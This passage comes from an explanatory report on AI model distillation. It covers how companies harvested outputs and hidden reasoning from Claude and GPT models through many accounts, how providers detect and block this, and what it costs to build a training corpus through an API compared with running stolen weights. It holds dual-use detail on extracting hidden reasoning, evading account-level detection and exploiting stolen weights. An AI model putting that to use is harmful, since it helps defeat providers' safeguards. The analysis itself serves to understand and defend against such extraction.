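Some of these signals appear only when the provider looks at many accounts together. The 16,000 requests that OpenAI counted in two days averaged about four per user. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 per account. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute a network of accounts to one organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. It can also require users to verify their identity.

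The agencies want providers to compare their observations with those of cloud platforms and of services that resell access to several models. A campaign spread over three providers may look unremarkable to each of them.

Measures to detect distillation can also make AI products harder for legitimate users to access. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said that AI companies detect and prevent misuse "with mixed success" and have to weigh prevention against easy access to their products. She was speaking of misuse in general, including cyberattacks and scams, but the same tradeoff applies to distillation.

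Even a very accurate detector can flag mostly innocent requests if distillation is rare. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of ordinary requests and catches 95 per cent of distillation requests. If one request in 100 is for distillation, a million requests produce 9,500 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so about nine flags in ten are correct. If only one in 10,000 is, a million requests produce 95 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so about nine in ten are wrong. Evidence from groups of accounts helps because an ordinary customer is unlikely to trigger several unrelated signals at once.

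### Results claimed for the defences

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90 to 99 per cent. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this figure is based on the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic put the system's false-positive rate at less than 0.1 per cent. The safeguards include limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, account bans and usage caps. Anthropic also bills repeat offenders for blocked requests.

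The fall is large enough to matter, but the figure covers only reasoning, not ordinary answers, and only the extraction that Anthropic detects. Suppose distillers were taking 100 units of reasoning, of which Anthropic could detect 90. If the safeguards cut those 90 units to 0.9 and left the other 10 untouched, Anthropic would measure a fall of 99 per cent, while the true fall would be about 89 per cent.

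The remaining exchanges could still be useful to a distiller. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, nearly twice the size of DeepSeek's sample set. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. At Alibaba's peak rate, two hours would yield about 250,000 exchanges, though a new campaign would probably run more slowly.

OpenAI reported in November that it had used six attacker models to test its own models with automated attacks that adapted to their responses. The next table shows how often the attacks recovered hidden reasoning. The first row comes from OpenAI and the second from Asianet Newsable.

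| Reasoning targeted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The first row shows a 270-fold improvement. A distiller would presumably use whichever attack worked better, so the 60-fold fall from 54.0 to 0.9 per cent is a fairer measure. If each success gave one trace, collecting 800,000 traces would have taken about 1.5 million attempts before and would take about 89 million now. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba show that a company can send that many requests, but so many failed attempts would be much easier to notice.

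This figure is an average over attacks that OpenAI chose, so it can hide a single attack that still works well. It is also not comparable with Anthropic's figure, which describes real traffic. Neither result covers student models trained on the visible output, and OpenAI's own study suggests that such models can do well after reinforcement learning.

Distillers may also respond to one company's defences by switching to another company's models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to distil cyber skills from Fable after the model's safeguards degraded the results. It says Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

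In late October The Information, a technology news site, reported similar distillation on a larger scale. According to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, people with direct knowledge told the site that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released on 17 October. IBTimes UK cites sources who said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser.

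The sources are anonymous, and there is another explanation for the timing. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, and distillers may simply want the newest strong model. During its earlier campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it, though no new safeguard had prompted the switch. In either case, OpenAI introduced stronger protections with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a month after the two student models came out.

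### Buying other people's transcripts

A company can also train on Claude's text without sending Claude any requests. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought conversation transcripts from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from intermediaries, such as applications and routing services, that logged their users' prompts and Claude's answers. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

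None of the signals listed above works well against this trade. The transcripts come from real users who paid for answers they wanted on varied tasks, so their requests are normal traffic. Nothing in that traffic shows that somebody will sell the conversation later. A provider can ban the resellers it finds, but it cannot recall transcripts that already exist.

Anthropic can make the transcripts less useful by encrypting Claude's reasoning, as it does on its newest models. Only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it again. If another account submits the reasoning, the API continues without it. Someone who buys a transcript therefore gets the prompts, the answers and any visible summary, but not the reasoning.

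That leaves a good deal to train on, especially in agentic work, where the transcript also records each action and its result. But the buyer has less control over the material. Guha and colleagues found that the choice of questions strongly affected how well a student reasoned, and a buyer of transcripts is limited to the questions other people asked. The buyer also can't have the teacher grade the student's answers or correct its mistakes.

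### After a theft of the weights

Every defence described so far depends on requests passing through the provider's servers. Someone with stolen weights runs the teacher on other hardware, where the provider can't see prompts, accounts or payments, limit the rate of queries, or cut off access partway through. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba had to move its traffic to a second pool, an interruption that someone with stolen weights would not face.

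The developer has the best chance of detecting the theft while it is happening, since moving a terabyte or so out of a protected system may leave traces in network and access logs. Detecting it afterwards wouldn't undo the copying, but the developer would at least know which model was stolen and could warn others.

The student's later behaviour might also reveal the theft. Similar answers are weak evidence that one company trained on another's responses, because text written by popular models is now common on the web. A student made by pruning the stolen model would be easier to identify if the thief published its weights, because the developer could compare them with the original's, although long retraining would blur the resemblance. A student that began as somebody else's open-weight model wouldn't have this resemblance. If the thief kept the student private, the developer might have nothing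 to examine.

API access has an advantage over theft because it includes the provider's new models. MiniMax could switch to a new Claude model within a day of its release, while a thief has only the model that was copied. An API customer also uses the provider's hardware to run the teacher. A thief needs enough accelerators to run the teacher as well as train the student, so limits on chip exports would constrain a thief in China more than they would a company distilling through an API.

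## The cost of a training corpus by API and by local inference

An API customer pays the provider for every token, while a thief pays for the processors that run the teacher. For a fine-tuning corpus, the two costs differ by a factor in the tens, but an AI company could afford either. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, so the difference can exceed a hundred million dollars.

### Ten million exchanges at list price

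Suppose a trainer wants ten million exchanges, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. The outputs would be slightly longer than DeepSeek's average programming sample. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the corpus costs:

input: 10⁷ × 2,000 × $4/10⁶ = $80,000

output: 10⁷ × 8,000 × $20/10⁶ = $1,600,000

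The total is $1.68 million, or 16.8 cents per exchange. Anthropic halves its prices for batch requests, which it processes when it has capacity. The same corpus from its other models would cost:

| Model | List price | Batch price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $4.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.68 million | $840,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $840,000 | $420,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $420,000 | $210,000 |

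Nearly all of the Opus bill is for output. Halving the outputs to 4,000 tokens saves $800,000, while halving the inputs saves only $40,000. Input costs more in agentic work, because each request resends the growing transcript. With 50,000 input tokens per exchange, the input would cost $2 million at full price. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for Opus 5.5 input that it has recently processed and cached, so the same input could cost as little as $100,000.

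The customer also pays for reasoning that the API doesn't return. If 6,000 of the 8,000 output tokens were hidden reasoning, the visible text would cost $80 per million tokens, not counting any summary of the reasoning. Someone running the stolen weights would keep all 8,000 tokens.

### What a campaign might really pay

The batch discount alone could halve the bill, since a distiller seldom needs an answer immediately. Anthropic also negotiates discounts with large customers, and its enterprise plans include incentives for committed spending. A campaign using false identities might have trouble negotiating, but it could repeatedly collect the free credits given to new users. Subscriptions have usage allowances instead of a price per token, and the Max and Ultra plans add $100 and $200 of API credits a month. Fees from the customers whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude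 may also have covered part of the cost.

The total cost also includes replacing banned accounts, any reseller's margin and, for repeat offenders, the blocked requests that Anthropic now bills. No accused company has published what it spent. At the list price and lengths assumed here, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would have cost about $25 million, but their real length and price are unknown.

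### The same corpus from a local teacher

Anthropic hasn't published the size of Opus 5.5, so this estimate uses DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which activate 37 billion parameters per token, as stand-ins for a stolen model.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a server with eight H100 processors processed 52,300 input tokens per second and generated 22,300 output tokens per second with 2,000-token prompts. Generation is slower for an 8,000-token answer because the model has to process more preceding text for each new token. LMSYS tested input processing and output generation separately, as if the other phase had unlimited capacity.

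DeepSeek's own service, with an average context of about 5,000 tokens, is a safer guide. By the figures LMSYS gives for comparison, each of its servers read 32,206 tokens per second and generated 14,800. At those rates the corpus takes:

input: 2 × 10¹⁰ / 32,206 = 621,000 seconds, or 172 server-hours

output: 8 × 10¹⁰ / 14,800 = 5.4 million seconds, or 1,502 server-hours

With eight processors per server, that is about 13,400 GPU-hours. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a rental price of $2.82 per hour for an H100. At that price, the corpus costs about $38,000, or 0.38 cents per exchange, which is 1/44 of the Opus list price. A cluster of 96 processors, the size LMSYS used, would generate the corpus in six days.

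The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate above | 13,400 | $38,000 |
| LMSYS's rates for short contexts | 8,800 | $25,000 |
| H100 at $3.39 an hour | 13,400 | $45,000 |
| H100 at $5.97 an hour | 13,400 | $80,000 |
| Teacher that uses 100 billion parameters per token | 36,200 | $102,000 |
| Software that runs at a fifth of the speed | 67,000 | $189,000 |
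| $5.97 an hour, larger teacher and slower software | 181,000 | $1.08 million |

The higher rental prices are realistic. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* cites a market median near $3.39 and a range of about $2 to $12. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives $5.97 for reserved capacity on Amazon's cloud. Supply can be a bigger obstacle than price. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and on-demand capacity sold out.

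Slow software is a serious risk for someone running an unfamiliar model. PyTorch describes how developers used better software to raise the throughput of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4 Pro from about 2,200 tokens per second per processor in April 2026 to 11,200 in June, on the same type of chip. A thief would have to do similar work in secret, unless the stolen files included the model developer's serving code.

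Larger models also cost more to run, though not in proportion to their size. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, costs about 3.5 times as much per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, on one type of chip and about nine times as much on another.

Newer chips lower the cost. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 26,156 input and 13,386 output tokens per second for each GB200 processor. At $3.68 an hour, SemiAnalysis' price for the closely related B200, the corpus would cost about $7,000. In NVIDIA's benchmark results, R1 generates only 4,024 tokens per second on each GB200, which would raise the cost to $20,000.

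A thief limited to older chips would lose some of this saving. For requests with much more input than output, SemiAnalysis prices R1 at $0.34 to $0.58 per million tokens on the older H200 (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*) and at $0.10 to $0.16 on the B200 (*Running DeepSeek R1 on B200*). Both ranges assume 50 tokens per second per user. A thief generating a training corpus has no users waiting for answers, so they can accept slower output and serve more requests at once. On the B200, reducing the speed per user from 200 to 30 tokens per second raises each processor's total output about fourfold.

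### Ten trillion tokens for pretraining

A small model may train on ten trillion tokens or more. That much Opus 5.5 output would cost $200 million at the list price or $100 million at the batch price, not counting input. It would take 1.25 billion responses of 8,000 tokens each, eight times as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

Someone with the weights can instead run the teacher over existing text and record its probabilities, as Google DeepMind does for Gemma. At 2 operations per parameter per token, a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs

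2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, this takes 5 × 10⁹ seconds, or 1.4 million GPU-hours. It would cost $3.9 million at $2.82 per GPU-hour and take 58 days on 1,000 GPUs.

The assumed speed is reasonable for an H100. LMSYS's reading rate for DeepSeek's model is equivalent to 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the rate of DeepSeek's service to 3.0 × 10¹⁴. The cost is proportional to the number of parameters the teacher uses per token, so it would fall to $2 million with 50 billion parameters and rise to $39 million with a trillion. It also depends on how well the software is optimised for the model. vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for running language models, measured 22,476 tokens per second for R1 when a GB300 processor only read text, but 7,360 for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, which it had not optimised as well.

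Most of the fiftyfold gap between $200 million and $3.9 million comes from paying for hardware instead of API tokens, which saves a factor of about 18. If the thief had the same teacher write ten trillion new tokens, the bill would be about $11 million, an estimate scaled up from the rates of DeepSeek's service. Scoring existing text instead of writing new text saves a further factor of about three.

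The $200 million buys new text generated by the teacher, with one sampled token at each position, while the $3.9 million buys the teacher's full probability distribution at each position of human-written text. For $11 million, a thief could have both the teacher's text and its probabilities, because the model already computes the probabilities to generate text.

### Why scoring is cheaper than generating

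A processor must read the teacher's weights from memory to use them. To score a document, it can read the weights once and apply them to all the tokens in parallel, because the whole document already exists. To generate text, it has to read the weights again for every new token, because each token depends on the ones before it.

The difference is large for a single text. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* gives a GB200 processor a memory speed of 8 terabytes per second and a peak of 10¹⁶ four-bit operations per second. For a teacher with 100 billion parameters in use, stored at four bits each:

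reading the weights: 50 gigabytes / 8 terabytes per second = 6.25 milliseconds

arithmetic for one token: 2 × 10¹¹ / 10¹⁶ = 0.02 milliseconds

A processor generating one text at a time would spend more than 99 per cent of its time waiting for memory. Scoring a 2,000-token document takes the same 6.25 milliseconds of memory reads but 40 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the arithmetic units stay busy.

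Providers narrow the gap by generating many texts at once, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. In this example, reading the weights would take as long as the arithmetic at about 310 simultaneous texts. A mixture-of-experts model needs more, because different texts use different experts. Each text also needs memory for its preceding tokens, which limits how many texts fit at once and slows long answers.

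In LMSYS's tests, the model read prompts about twice as fast as it generated text. vLLM's figures for R1 suggest that reading is about five times as fast. Its GB300 produced 3,072 output tokens per second while also processing prompts twice as long as the answers. Excluding the time spent on prompts, it generated about 4,200 tokens per second.

An API that returns only text can't provide this cheaper operation, because its servers compute a distribution at every position of a prompt but send back only the model's continuation. Even if the API would continue a document from any point, sampling one token at each of 2,000 positions would take about 2 million input tokens and cost about $8, or roughly $0.45 if nearly all the input came from the cache. Scoring the document locally takes one GPU-second, costs less than a tenth of a cent and gives the full distribution at every position.

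### Filtering, prompts and the student's training

Both the thief and the API customer must also pay to train the student. For an 8-billion-parameter student, three passes over the 100-billion-token fine-tuning corpus take about 10,000 GPU-hours, or $28,000. This is close to what the thief pays for the corpus and under 2 per cent of what the API customer pays at list price. Pretraining the same student on ten trillion tokens costs about $940,000.

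Checking answers against a key, removing duplicates and filtering with a small model also cost the same on both routes, but using the teacher as the judge costs more by API. Having Opus 5.5 read each of the ten million exchanges and write a 200-token verdict would add $440,000 at the list price, while the local teacher could do it for about $20,000.

Discarding bad answers multiplies the difference in cost. If only one answer in four is good enough, a corpus of ten million takes 40 million attempts, which cost $6.7 million through the API and $151,000 locally. For a problem that the teacher solves once in 20 tries, a correct answer costs an average of $3.36 through the API and about 8 cents locally. Repeated requests for the same hard problems may also look suspicious to a provider, while a thief who runs the teacher locally can repeat them as often as needed.

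Good prompts are scarce, but both trainers can take them from public collections or have the teacher write them. Generating ten million prompts of 2,000 tokens each would cost $400,000 with Opus 5.5 and about $8,500 with the local model. The thief controls the exact text that enters the model. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a model tuned for conversation will often write a plausible user request, which may resemble the prompts its developer trained it on. An API normally adds these markers itself, and the customer supplies the request.

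Cheap text matters most while a trainer is still looking for a good training recipe. Generating new exchanges of the length assumed here for 1,000 experiments of the size that Guha and colleagues ran (31,600 examples each) would cost $5.3 million with Opus 5.5 and about $120,000 locally. An API customer can reduce the bill by reusing answers, running smaller trials, or following the published recipes.

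### The scale at which cost matters

| Corpus | API, list price | API, batch price | Local teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exchanges | $168 | $84 | $4 |
| 800,000 exchanges | $134,000 | $67,000 | $3,000 |
| 10 million exchanges | $1.68 million | $840,000 | $38,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens for pretraining | $200 million | $100 million | $3.9 million to score existing text |

The first two rows match the number of samples used to train s1 and DeepSeek's small reasoning models. At that scale, the price of the text would hardly affect a company's choice between an API and stolen weights, though it could matter to a student or a small research group.

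The local figures also leave out the cost of stealing the weights and getting them to run. If F is that fixed cost, and c_A and c_L are the costs per exchange by API and locally, the thief starts to save money after

N = F / (c_A − c_L)

exchanges. Suppose F is $1 million, an invented figure. The thief breaks even at about 6 million exchanges against the list price and at about 12 million against the batch price. Below that, theft is the more expensive way to get text, and its advantages have to come from what the API withholds.

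Local inference would save up to $1.6 million on ten million exchanges, which would matter to a small company but not much to a large developer. Repeated experiments, heavy filtering or agentic work with long transcripts could raise the saving to several million dollars. Cost clearly favors local inference only when the student needs hundreds of billions of teacher tokens or more. Half a trillion output tokens would cost $10 million at the API's list price and about $570,000 from a local teacher that uses 100 billion parameters per token.

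Few API customers would pay $100 million or more for a pretraining corpus when they can download a pretrained student for free, and a thief could do the same. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary pretraining eventually catches up with distillation, so even at $3.9 million, scoring may be worth paying for on only part of the corpus.
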